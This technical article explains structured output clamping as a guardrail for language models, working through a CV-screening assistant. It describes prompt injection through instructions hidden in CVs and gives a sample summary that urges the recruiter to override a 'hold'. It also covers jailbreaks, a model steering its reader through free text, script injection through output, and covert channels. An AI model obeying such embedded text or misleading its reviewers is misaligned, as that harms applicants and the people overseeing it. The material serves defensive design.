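# The limits of structured output clamping as a language-model guardrail

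## What output clamping is and where it sits among guardrails

Structured output clamping limits what a language model can pass to the software around it. A developer asks the model for an answer in a fixed format, usually a short form with named fields, and the system ensures that some of those fields end up with values from an allowed set. Developers use the technique largely because a badly formed answer can break the program that reads it. These limits can also serve as a guardrail, a measure that keeps a model's output and its effects within acceptable bounds.

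A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. This process doesn't guarantee an answer that another program can use. A model asked for a mark out of 100 might return "82", "82/100", or a paragraph with the number somewhere in the middle.

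Structured output is the usual remedy. The model answers in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled values that applications use to exchange data, and a schema defines which fields the answer must have and which values each field may take. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, developers who use the feature need not worry that the model will omit a required field or invent a value for a field with a fixed list of options.

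### An assistant that reads CVs

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. The model receives a job description and a candidate's CV, and it returns three fields:

```json
{
  "decision": "hold",
  "score": 64,
  "summary": "Six years in payroll, two as team lead. No experience with the software named in the advert."
}
```

The "decision" field is enumerated, meaning its value must come from a fixed list: reject, hold or interview. The "score" is an integer from 0 to 100. The "summary" is a free-text field that can hold any string of up to 500 characters, and a recruiter reads it.

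An output is schema-valid if it conforms to the schema, whatever its content means. If the assistant returns "interview" and 95 for a candidate who lacks a legally required licence for the job, the output is still schema-valid. An output is semantically safe if its meaning and effects are acceptable under a stated policy, such as the company's hiring rules. Much of the difficulty with clamping comes from treating schema validity as evidence of semantic safety.

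### Masking, rejecting and replacing

The easiest approach is to paste the schema into the prompt and ask the model to follow it, but the model may not comply. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), which studies nine models prompted this way, distinguishes this approach from methods that enforce the schema during generation. Clamping keeps bad values out without relying on the model to comply, and there are three common ways to do it.

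One way is to mask tokens while the model is generating. At each step the software blocks every token that would break the schema. Engineers call this constrained decoding. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for pulling structured data out of documents, describes it as a feature that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell, though each company supports only part of the schema language. These gaps affect even the small form above. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists enumerated values as supported but number ranges and string lengths as unsupported, so the mask can restrict "decision" to its three labels and make "score" an integer, but it cannot apply a 0-to-100 range or a 500-character limit. OpenAI does support minimum and maximum values for numbers, except on fine-tuned models.

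Developers can also let the model finish, check the answer against the schema with ordinary code, and ask again if the check fails. OpenAI recommends a validation library, possibly with retries, for its older "JSON mode", which ensures valid JSON but not any particular set of fields. Retrying takes time and costs money, and the developer still has to decide what to do if every attempt fails. Masking and checking also work well together. Anthropic's code libraries remove unsupported limits from a schema before sending it, then validate the response.

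The last way is to accept the answer and overwrite whatever is wrong with it. A score of 137 becomes 100, and a label not on the list becomes a default. Some guardrail software does this to whole responses. In a system for Drupal, an open-source platform for building websites, a check on the model's output can pass, block, or rewrite the text before the user sees it.

Here is how each method would treat three bad values from the CV assistant, assuming the mask supports all the limits in the schema.

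| The model was about to return | Mask | Reject and retry | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score of 137 | The number comes out as something from 0 to 100 | The program discards the answer and asks again | The program stores 100 |
| The decision "maybe" | Only reject, hold or interview can appear | The program discards the answer and asks again | The program stores the default, "hold" |
| A summary of 640 characters | The text has to end by character 500 | The program discards the answer and asks again | The program cuts the text at character 500 |

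All three methods return either a permitted value or no value, but none guarantees that a permitted value is the right one. For example, if the maximum score is 100 and the model generates its number digit by digit, a mask that blocks the 7 in 137 can leave 13, which is permitted but probably reflects the model's assessment much less accurately than 100 would.

Silent replacement also hides errors. A score of 137 is a sign that something went wrong. The model may have confused the scale with that of a test mentioned in the job description, or the CV may contain text written to push the score up. Once the program replaces 137 with 100 and discards the original, the recruiter sees a perfect score and nobody has a reason to look closer. Defaults hide errors too, since an application marked "hold" looks the same whether the model chose that label or produced gibberish. A program can avoid this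 by logging the original value and flagging the replacement. Masking hides errors more thoroughly, because the illegal value never appears in the output.

### Protections inside and outside the model

A model-side guardrail relies on the model's own behaviour, such as safety training or a line in the prompt that tells the model to disregard any instructions it finds inside a CV. A system-side guardrail sits outside the model, such as a filter on inputs or outputs, a validator, a limit on what the software has permission to do, or a monitor that watches its actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) has a separate "user-level" class for cases where a person must approve an action. The simpler two-way division counts human approval as system-side, because the person is also outside the model.

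Clamping is a system-side guardrail. The mask removes "maybe" from the options regardless of how the model was trained or what the CV contains, and the validator is a few lines of conventional code. A schema that exists only in the prompt is a model-side guardrail, even if its wording is identical. Security researchers value clamping because it works independently of the model's training and input. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose several designs that let a model read an untrusted document but return only something like a number or a yes-or-no value, which greatly limits what a hostile document can make the model do.

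GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about official guidance, uses both kinds of protection. It reached the public in the GOV.UK app in spring 2026. Hargrove (2026), in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, reported that more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions between a quiet release in March and the official launch in May.

Some of GOV.UK Chat's protection is on the model side. The prompt tells the model to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance, and the model picks a response strategy from a predefined set, according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The rest consists of checks before and after the model writes its answer. The simplest is a pattern match. *GOV.UK Chat*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's October 2025 record of the tool, describes software that rejects any question containing a string shaped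 like a phone number, email address or card number.

The remaining checks have to judge meaning, so the service uses a language model again. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* documents two of them. An input check returns pass or fail, depending on whether the user's question looks like an attempt to manipulate the system. An output check examines the finished answer for content the service wants to exclude, such as personal data, advice on anything illegal, or political rhetoric. It returns "False" if the answer is acceptable, or "True" with the numbers of the rules the answer broke.

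Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) explains that the developers added an output check because red-team testing, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, had exposed several scenarios that they did not believe prompt engineering could resolve. They chose a single model call covering all the rules over one call per rule because it was faster and cheaper and had shown good accuracy in tests. They also noted the risk that false alarms would block good answers.

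Each of these checks is itself a model call, separate from the one that writes the answer. Its reply is short and has a fixed form, much like the "decision" field in the CV example, so ordinary code can act on it. The fixed form does not affect whether "pass" was the correct verdict. DSIT reports that outside testing, including work by the UK's AI Security Institute, found the chatbot resilient overall but could not rule out a successful attack. The Government Digital Service also acknowledges that no application of this kind is "completely foolproof".

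### Who is hostile

Whether a guardrail is adequate depends on whom it has to stop. The relevant terms differ mainly in which party is the adversary.

In a jailbreak, the hostile party is the user, who gives a model input that gets it to produce what its developer forbids. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) says that jailbreaking takes deliberate effort, and that someone who uses the chatbot in everyday ways is highly unlikely to see harmful output. The CV assistant's user is the recruiter, so a recruiter who coaxed it into speculating about applicants' religion would be jailbreaking it.

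In a prompt injection, text in the material a model processes diverts the model from its assigned task. The attacker is whoever planted the text, and the user may be the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses a recruiting system very like the one above. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve the application, and the model may follow it because it has no built-in way to tell instructions from data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also apply the term to attacks by the user, while other writers call those "direct" and the hidden-text kind "indirect". The narrower sense is more useful for the CV assistant, because the applicant and the recruiter want different things and only the recruiter can type into the system. The value this applicant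 wants, "interview", is also on the allowed list, so the clamp would not block it.

An adaptive attacker is one who knows or probes the defence and changes approach in response. The attacker might be a user or an outsider, such as an applicant who applies under several names to see which version of the CV gets through. A defence that holds against a fixed list of known attacks may do much worse against someone who can study it. The GOV.UK Chat team kept its prompts private when it published its code. Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* explains that the team's jailbreak testing had shown that access to the prompts would give a malicious actor a significant advantage.

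A determined model is itself the adversary. It pursues an output or effect its operators do not want, with or without an outside attacker. The CV assistant might favour certain candidates, or use the summary to steer the recruiter, even if the recruiter and applicant are both honest. Model-side guardrails are weakest in this case because they depend on the behaviour that has gone wrong. A mask on the "decision" field still limits that field to three labels, but the model chooses among them and also writes the 500 characters that the recruiter reads.

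How much the company can rely on its clamp then depends on the answers to three questions. How much of the output does the clamp cover, given that one of the three fields is open text? Can any checker reliably judge the part the clamp doesn't cover? If no single checker can, do further guardrails inside and around the model together cover that part?

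## How clamping is enforced and what exactly it guarantees

Masking is the only clamping method that gets a permitted value from the model itself on the first attempt. Providers advertise it in strong terms. Anthropic lists "always valid" among the benefits of its structured outputs, yet the same page describes several situations in which a response may not match its schema. Both statements are fair, because masking gives a mathematical guarantee that holds only under certain conditions and covers less than a developer might assume.

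### From a schema to a mask

The engine, the software that applies the mask, first compiles the schema into rules it can check one character at a time. A finite automaton is enough for the "decision" field. It has a fixed number of states joined by arrows, each labeled with a character. The state just after the opening quotation mark has arrows for "r", "h" and "i". The "r" arrow leads to a state whose only arrow is for "e", and so on until "reject" is complete and only a closing quotation mark can follow.

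A finite automaton can't check JSON as a whole, because objects can be nested to any depth and the automaton can't keep track of an unlimited number of open brackets. A push-down automaton can, because it adds a stack, a memory in which it records each opening bracket and removes it at the matching close. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe the usual division of labour in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*: a lexer groups characters into units such as strings and commas, and a parser uses the stack to check that the units come in a legal order. Among the open-source engines, Outlines uses finite automata and XGrammar uses push-down automata, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

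Since a token often spans several characters, the engine has to work out which whole tokens fit the current state. Let $L$ be the set of complete texts that the schema allows, $x$ the text so far and $V$ the model's vocabulary. Li and colleagues define the permitted next tokens, written here as $A(x)$, like this:

$$A(x)=\{v\in V : xvy\in L \text{ for some continuation } y\}$$

In words, a token is allowed if there is at least one way of finishing the text that satisfies the schema. The engine gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

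$$p'(v\mid x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p(v\mid x)}{\sum_{u\in A(x)}p(u\mid x)} & \text{if } v\in A(x)\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as a loop. The engine updates the parser with the text so far, computes the mask, runs the model, applies the mask and picks a token. It repeats these steps until it picks the special token that ends the text. The mask allows that token only when the text is already a member of $L$, so the model can't stop before the output is complete.

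Testing every token at every step is slow, since Llama 3 has 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 has 262,000. Much of the engineering goes into avoiding that work, but some shortcuts make the check less accurate. Li and colleagues note that the SynCode engine checks only the first two units of each token, which lets certain invalid tokens through.

### How a refusal becomes a decision

Suppose the CV assistant receives a scan so poor that the model can't read most of it. The model has just written the opening quotation mark of the "decision" value. It assigns a probability of 0.96 to non-answers such as "unable to say" and splits the remaining 0.04 among the three labels. Assume each option is a single token. The engine sets the 0.96 to zero and divides the other probabilities by 0.04.

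| What the model might write next | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Words declining to judge | 0.96 | 0 |
| reject | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| hold | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| interview | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The mask has turned a near-certain refusal into a valid decision. If the software samples tokens according to their probabilities, half of such candidates get "reject", and if it always takes the most probable token, all of them do. The JSON that reaches the recruiter doesn't show the 0.96. The later fields may make the refusal even harder to detect, because the model writes the score and the summary to follow text that already contains "reject". A company that runs its own model could log how much probability the mask removes at each step and send the extreme cases to a person.

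When a label takes several tokens, masking can turn an unlikely answer into the most common one, because the engine checks only that a valid ending exists, however unlikely the model is to choose it. Suppose the model gives the first token "in" a probability of 0.60 and "reject" 0.40. Both pass the mask. After "in", the model would nearly always write "insufficient evidence", which is not an allowed label, and would write "interview" with a probability of only 0.05. The mask blocks "sufficient" and allows only "terview", so the output is "interview" 60% of the time, although the unmasked model gives it a probability of just 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. Discarding invalid answers and sampling again would produce "interview" about 7% of the time (0.03 out of 0.43). Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical arithmetic example of the same problem, in which a mask blocks the comma in "89,000" and the model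 goes on to write "890000".

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* acknowledges that masking can make the content worse when the right answer lies outside the grammar, but calls this rare for well-trained models and well-designed schemas. That may be true of routine documents, but a schema that gives the model no way to decline isn't well designed for an unreadable CV.

### Giving a refusal somewhere to go

One remedy is to add a fourth label, "cannot_assess", to the list. The prompt also has to explain the label, because otherwise the model might still put 0.95 of its probability on its own wording and only 0.01 on the new label. After masking, "cannot_assess" would then get 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20, and "reject" would still lead with 0.40. If the prompt explains the label and the model puts 0.90 on it, with 0.06 left on other wordings, the label's share after masking is 0.90 / 0.94, or about 0.96.

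OpenAI gives similar advice in its documentation. It warns that the model will try to follow the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, which can lead to invented content, and suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. A schema that offers "cannot_assess" also needs to let the model leave the other fields unanswered, because a compulsory score would still force it to make up a number. OpenAI requires every field to be present, but a developer can allow "null" as a value, which the program can read as "no score".

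A label of this kind is for tasks the model can't do. The large providers report safety refusals differently. OpenAI returns them in a separate field called "refusal", which the program can check before it reads anything else. Anthropic gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. The refusal takes precedence over the schema, so the text may not match the schema even though the request returns the usual success status. A program that checks only that status could pass the refusal to its JSON parser as if it were an answer.

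These providers let the output break the format to preserve a model-side guardrail. The basic loop that Geng and colleagues describe doesn't allow this, so a company that runs an open model behind its own mask has to build in the exception itself.

### What the guarantee covers

Clamping guarantees that a completed output belongs to $L$, provided that the compiled rules match the schema and the mask stays on for the whole response. This holds because at every step the engine keeps only tokens that can still lead to a valid output, and it allows the end token only when the text is already valid.

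That argument doesn't address which member of $L$ appears. The "decision" and "score" fields alone allow 3 × 101 = 303 combinations, and all of them pass, including "interview" with a score of 0. The model selects one of these combinations, along with a summary from a vastly larger set of strings. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) found that masking brought five small models to 100% schema validity on 14 tasks, but content errors remained.

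A stricter schema could shrink $L$. JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas, has an "if" keyword that could tie low scores to "reject", but none of the six engines that Geng and colleagues examined supported the keyword.

### How much of a schema the engines enforce

Whether the compiled rules match the schema depends on the engine. Geng and colleagues built the JSONSchemaBench benchmark from about 10,000 schemas used in real projects and ran it on four open-source engines, in versions from late 2024, and on OpenAI's and Google's services.

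Coverage can mean three things. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine accepts without an error. Empirical coverage is the share for which the output also passes a validator. True coverage is the share for which the engine allows every valid output and blocks every invalid one. Testing can't establish true coverage because there are infinitely many possible outputs. The table gives the declared and empirical figures for two sets of schemas from GitHub, one with 10 to 30 fields per schema and one with 100 to 500.

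| Engine | Accepted, 10–30 fields | Valid output, 10–30 fields | Accepted, 100–500 fields | Valid output, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| Google Gemini | 8% | 7% | under 1% | not reported |

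The commercial services rejected most schemas but produced valid output for nearly all of those they accepted. The open-source engines accepted far more schemas but failed more often. Outlines failed mainly because generation ran past a 40-second limit. The two groups aren't directly comparable, since the open-source engines ran with a small Llama model and the services used their own models. Guidance, which did best on most of the sets, is a Microsoft project, and several of the paper's authors work at Microsoft.

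For a guardrail, the kind of failure matters more than the rate. If an engine rejects a schema with an error, the developer knows there is a problem, but if it accepts the schema and ignores one of its limits, invalid output can get through without anyone knowing. Geng and colleagues looked for this second kind of failure with the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid examples. XGrammar had compilation errors in only 3 of the suite's categories but allowed at least one invalid example in 38. Guidance had compilation errors in 25 categories but allowed an invalid example in only one.

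These holes may not show up in the empirical figures, because a model often writes valid output even where no mask forces it to. The benchmark took only one output per schema, and nobody was trying to mislead the model. The test suite is therefore a better guide to how well an engine would resist an adaptive attacker.

All six engines supported the enumerated values in the CV form, but only Guidance and llama.cpp supported both the 0-to-100 range and the 500-character limit.

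### Where support stands in 2026

Commercial support has widened since then. OpenAI now lists support for text patterns, number ranges and array lengths, all of which the benchmark's checklist marks as missing. Google's *Structured outputs* also lists number ranges and array lengths. Neither Google nor Anthropic lists support for string length limits, so with either provider the cap on the summary needs a separate check. Databricks's *Structured outputs* still rules out patterns and several keywords for combining schemas.

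Papers from this year report gaps of varying size in schema support. *STAGE* (2026), a study of training models to produce JSON, found that XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 test schemas. *DConstrain* (2026) presents an engine for diffusion language models, which refine a stretch of text over several passes instead of writing it strictly from left to right. The engine failed on 1,072 schemas, 18.6% of the full set, and 274 of those failures came from limits on time, memory or size.

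Engines have also become more likely to report what they can't enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic both return an error for an unsupported schema, as does vLLM, a widely used program for running open models. vLLM's *backend_xgrammar* checks for features that XGrammar lacks, including "multipleOf", which requires a number to be a multiple of some value, and "uniqueItems", which requires the items in a list to differ. But even a schema that compiles doesn't guarantee valid output. In *STAGE*, among schemas that compiled, XGrammar raised an untrained model's schema validity from 92.1% to 95.2%.

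Convenience features can reintroduce unenforced limits without warning. When Anthropic's code libraries strip an unsupported limit from a schema, they copy it into the field's description, where the model reads it as text. The 0-to-100 range then becomes a model-side guardrail instead of a system-side one, unless the library also validates the response. Ordinary validators can also miss violations. Geng and colleagues point out that under the current JSON Schema standard, validators ignore the "format" keyword by default, and that the Python library they used checks it only if a developer turns the check on. By default, a field marked as an email address therefore accepts text that isn't one, such as "ask the receptionist".

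As a documented exception, Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of values in enumerated fields. The model may return a label capitalised differently, typically at the start of a word that follows a space, and the response completes with no error. The label "cannot assess" could come back as "cannot Assess", and a program that looks for an exact match would miss it. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing values. Using an underscore instead of a space, as in "cannot_assess", should also make the problem less likely.

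### Answers that never finish

Every request has a token limit, and a response that reaches it stops there, even if the JSON is incomplete. Suppose the assistant is writing a score of 64 and the limit falls after the 6. The text has no closing brace, so a strict parser rejects it. A lenient parser that repairs broken JSON might add the brace and store a score of 6, and the error would remain unless a later check detected that the summary was missing.

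OpenAI and Anthropic both flag responses that hit the limit. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* also lists a code for responses that fill the model's context window, the most text it can handle at once, and tells developers to treat them as truncated. A program should check these flags before it reads the JSON.

Raising the token limit doesn't always help, because the mask keeps a valid ending possible without steering the model towards it. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) repeated its JSON experiments with limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Schema validity stayed well below 100% for all the existing methods and models, and for most methods it changed little as the limit rose. The decoder could keep nesting new objects and lists without ever finishing, even though each step was valid. The paper proposes measuring how far the text is from a valid ending and guiding generation towards one.

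OpenAI had seen similar behaviour by 2024. In a comment quoted on software developer Willison's blog, OpenAI's Ted Sanders described failures in its structured modes as "rarer but more catastrophic", because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output. The CV form has no nested objects, so this is most likely to happen in the summary, especially where the mask doesn't enforce its length.

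### Who writes the schema

Whoever writes the schema decides what $L$ contains, so the mask protects the company only if the company can trust that author. If someone deletes "reject" and "hold" from the list, the formula gives "interview" a probability of 1 for every CV, and every output still passes validation.

The schema can also influence the model as text. Anthropic's service automatically adds a prompt that explains the expected format, and OpenAI recommends clear field names and descriptions because they improve the output. A description can therefore carry instructions, so one written by an outsider can be used for prompt injection. Research has also found that someone who controls the grammar can weaken a model's refusals.

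Outside text can end up in a schema by accident. A recruitment tool might build an enumerated field called "latest_employer" from the company names in each CV, which would let applicants write part of the schema. Putting personal data in a schema also creates a privacy risk. Anthropic caches schemas for up to 24 hours, separately from the messages, and tells customers not to put protected health information in them.

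An outsider's schema can also waste resources. Anthropic warns that each optional field roughly doubles part of the compiled grammar, so it allows at most 24 optional fields per request and stops compiling after 180 seconds. OpenAI caps a schema at 1,000 enumerated values. A company can avoid most of these problems by keeping the schema in its own code and reviewing changes to it like any other code change. If customers need different forms, they can choose from a set the company has already written.

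## Why clamping some fields leaves free text unconstrained

Even if the company writes the schema itself and the engine fully enforces it, the "summary" field can still hold almost any text of up to 500 characters. Tightening the other two fields doesn't change that.

### The product of the fields

The schema checks each field on its own. Let $D$ be the set of three labels, $S$ the set of 101 scores, and $T$ the set of all strings of up to 500 characters. An output passes if its decision is in $D$, its score is in $S$ and its summary is in $T$. Ignoring the field names and punctuation, which are the same every time, the set of allowed outputs is every combination of the three:

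$$L=D\times S\times T$$

In a product like this, restricting one factor doesn't restrict another. For any decision $d$ and score $s$, the summaries that can appear beside them are:

$$\{t : (d,s,t)\in L\}=T$$

If the company deletes "interview" from the list of labels, the number of allowed outputs falls by a third, but the model can still pair "hold" with any summary it could before.

The last premise concerns what $T$ contains. A fair account of a candidate, a home address, a web link and an order to the recruiter are all strings, and the schema treats them alike. It follows that any message of up to 500 characters can appear in a schema-valid output, next to any decision and any score. This output passes every check:

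```json
{
  "decision": "hold",
  "score": 64,
  "summary": "The hold is a system error. This is the strongest applicant so far, so please book her interview today."
}
```

The recruiter sees "hold" in one column and a request for an interview in the next. The summary could just as easily include a health condition from the candidate's CV, even though the hiring rules require the assistant to leave it out.

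The token mask doesn't help either, because nearly every token can still lead to a valid ending once the summary has begun.

A rule that links fields, such as one tying low scores to "reject", makes $L$ smaller than the full product but doesn't change $T$ unless it mentions the text. A rule that allows only one particular sentence with "hold" does restrict the summary, because it turns the summary into an enumerated field.

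Models rarely write a summary that contradicts their own decision, but the schema doesn't require the two to agree. A company that assumes they will agree is relying on the model's behaviour, which an applicant who hides instructions in a CV is trying to change.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a case study of a CV-screening assistant. In one of their designs, a separate model call reads each CV and returns only a score or a few fixed facts, such as years of experience. An attacker can still raise the ranking of their own CV, but can't affect how the system treats anyone else's. If a model also reads the top-ranked CVs and writes a summary of the candidates, however, instructions hidden in any of those CVs can influence the summary. An attacker has a good chance of reaching that group, since the job advert is public and anyone can tailor a CV to it.

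In an example from the same paper, a user asks an email assistant to send the day's schedule to his boss. Before reading the calendar, the assistant fixes its plan to read today's entries and then write to that one address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can alter the body of the email in any way. These are analyses of designs, not experiments, so they show what an attacker could do but not how often the attack would work.

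### How much each field can carry

Information theory gives a way to compare the fields. A field with $N$ possible values can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. For the summary, assume an alphabet of 96 symbols, which covers the 95 printable characters in basic English text plus the line break. Ignoring shorter strings, which add almost nothing to the total, the two capacities are:

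$$\log_2(3\times 101)\approx 8.2 \text{ bits}\qquad\qquad 500\times\log_2 96\approx 3{,}290 \text{ bits}$$

| Part of the output | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Score | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Decision and score together | 303 | 8.2 bits |
| Summary | about $96^{500}$ | 3,290 bits |

The free-text summary can hold about 400 times as much information as the two clamped fields, decision and score, combined. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, which is more than the clamped fields can hold in a single response. The summary can hold 45 phone numbers separated by spaces.

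These figures are upper bounds. A field reaches its maximum only if every value is equally likely and the reader can tell all the values apart. If the assistant rejects 70% of candidates, holds 20% and interviews 10%, each decision carries about 1.2 bits on average, below the maximum of 1.6. The summary falls much further below its bound, because nearly all of the $96^{500}$ strings are gibberish and a recruiter would notice. To pass as English, a summary must follow rules of spelling and grammar, which make each letter partly predictable from the ones before it.

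In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated how much information English text carries once a reader takes account of its predictability. In his experiments, a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, trying each letter until they got it right. The more often the first guess is right, the less information the letters add. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the first guess was right 79 times.

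Shannon used the number of guesses to calculate lower and upper bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for ordinary literary English when the person could see the previous 100 letters. At that rate, a 500-character summary carries roughly 300 to 650 bits. Later work supports the upper figure. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, report that Cover and King used a gambling method on the same text in 1978 and got an upper bound of 1.25 bits per letter.

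The estimate may be somewhat low for CV summaries. Shannon used an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, with no digits or punctuation, and took his samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. He noted that people generally did worse at guessing newspaper and scientific writing, and a summary full of job titles and dates is probably harder to guess too. Even so, 300 bits is about 36 times what the clamped fields can hold.

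Capacity measures how many different messages can get through, not how much harm they can do. Marking an unlicensed candidate "interview" takes less than two bits, but it could be the most damaging thing the assistant does that day. Someone can review all 303 combinations of decision and score in an afternoon and write a rule for each. The summary has too many possible versions for that, so any check on it has to generalise to text its designer has never seen.

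### Lampson's confinement problem

The idea that a system can carry messages its designers didn't intend is much older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Blocking the program's access to other files isn't enough, because it could still message another program or affect the computer's speed in a way the program's owner can observe.

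One of Lampson's examples closely resembles the CV form. A program bills a customer for its services, and the program's owner must receive a copy of the bill, so the program could use it to leak information about the customer. Lampson thought that suitably restricting the bill's format would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures. The CV form's decision and score, at 8.2 bits, are like a bill in a restricted format, but its free-text summary is like a large comments box added to that bill.

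Lampson divided the possible leaks into three categories. Storage channels are files and other stored data that a program outside the confinement can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the system. The summary is a legitimate channel because the company created it to send text to the recruiter, even if the message it carries is unintended. A security reviewer looking for hidden routes out of the system could easily overlook a field that is on the recruiter's screen.

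For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson's rule was that the customer must be able to determine everything the program puts into them. He pointed out that this is possible even for a bill, because vendors usually publish their prices, so the customer can calculate the bill and the vendor can reject the order if it disagrees. Applied strictly to the CV assistant, the rule would require the company to work out the text of each summary itself, so the model would no longer be writing it. For covert channels, Lampson also suggested limiting the channel's capacity, a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage. The 500-character limit restricts the summary's capacity in the same way, but still leaves it very high.

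Lampson was concerned only with secrecy. He observed that a program that does its job badly produces wrong results as evidence, while a leak usually leaves no sign. Free text in a CV assistant adds a risk that the bill in his example didn't have, because the person who receives the text may act on it.

### Who or what reads the text

Whether the summary does any harm depends on who or what reads it. If the software acts only on "decision" and nobody reads the summary, the summary's wording has no effect on the application. In that case the clamp is useful because it limits the software to three actions.

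A summary can mislead the recruiter it is written for, pressure her, or show her private information she shouldn't have. Her ability to notice that something is wrong is a limited safeguard. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that even an attentive user could miss data hidden in invisible characters. The recruiter also often has nothing to compare the summary with, because she reads it to avoid reading the whole CV.

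The reader might also be another language model. Suppose the company adds a second model that reads the summaries of all the shortlisted candidates and drafts a comparison for the hiring manager. A hostile CV can corrupt only its own entry through the clamped fields, for example by getting a false score of 100 that moves the candidate up the list. But its free-text summary can include an instruction that affects other candidates, such as to ignore anyone who has worked for a particular firm.

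Willison, commenting on the design-patterns paper, recommends assuming that anyone who gets malicious text into a model's input has complete control over what the model does next, including any tools it can use. This probably overstates what usually happens, since models do ignore some malicious instructions, but it is a reasonable assumption for planning because the schema does nothing to stop the text from reaching the second model.

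Model output can also harm conventional programs if software passes it to them without enough checking or cleaning. OWASP, an open security community, includes this problem in its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, as *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. If a web page inserts the output directly, the browser may run any script it contains. Similar problems arise if software uses the output as a database query, a system command, a file path or part of an email template.

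The OWASP entry compares this to giving users indirect access to extra functions, because whoever influences the prompt can influence the output. For example, a job applicant has no login to the company's recruitment system. But if the recruiter's page renders the summary as HTML, a script the applicant got into the summary could run in the recruiter's browser while she is logged in. OWASP mainly recommends treating the model like any other user and checking its output before a back-end function acts on it.

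OWASP separates this risk from overreliance, where people trust output that is wrong or inappropriate. The CV assistant may write a summary that invents six years of payroll experience but is safe for the browser to display, while an accurate summary may contain a dangerous link. A company needs to address both risks, usually with separate fixes.

The current edition of the list, published in August 2026, is the work of hundreds of experts and was informed by thousands of real incidents, according to OWASP (2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a review by a security software company, reports that improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, even though the entry was broadened to include text terminals and programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in a model's output. Invicti attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. The lower rank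 doesn't mean the problem has become rarer, because three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote by practitioners and only one-quarter from incident data.

Automatic fetching is a particular concern for free text because it doesn't require the recruiter to make a mistake, such as clicking a link. If an email program or chat window loads an outside image when it displays a message, it sends a request to another server, and that request can carry information.

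If a company logs the model's original output, anyone who reads the log can also read the summary. Logs are easy to forget, so private details may stay there long after the company has deleted the application. The text could also harm the engineer who opens the log. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that control codes in text can move the cursor, clear the screen or create fake prompts in a terminal. In some terminals they can run code.

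### What the usual remedies remove and leave

The simplest remedy is a shorter length limit. Cutting the summary from 500 characters to 50 reduces its maximum capacity from about 3,290 bits to 330, which greatly limits how much personal data can leak in one response. It does less to prevent persuasion, because "Interview her today. Ignore the score." fits in 38 characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a 30-character limit on the names of functions that a coding assistant takes from untrusted documentation, as part of a strict format that is unlikely to let an injection through. Willison doubts that this is enough, since a creative attacker might write a harmful instruction as a function name. Neither tested the limit, but 30 characters can still carry nearly 200 bits, which is some reason for caution.

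Short limits can also introduce errors if the software enforces them by cutting the text. Cutting "Suitable for the night shift only if she renews her licence" after "shift" removes the condition. Rejecting the summary and asking for a shorter one avoids this.

A character pattern restricts which characters the text can contain. This is useful because a JSON string can otherwise hold any of the more than 150,000 characters in Unicode, the international standard for text. A pattern that allows only a short list of visible characters blocks terminal control codes and invisible characters. Excluding angle brackets, slashes and colons as well blocks most web code and ordinary links.

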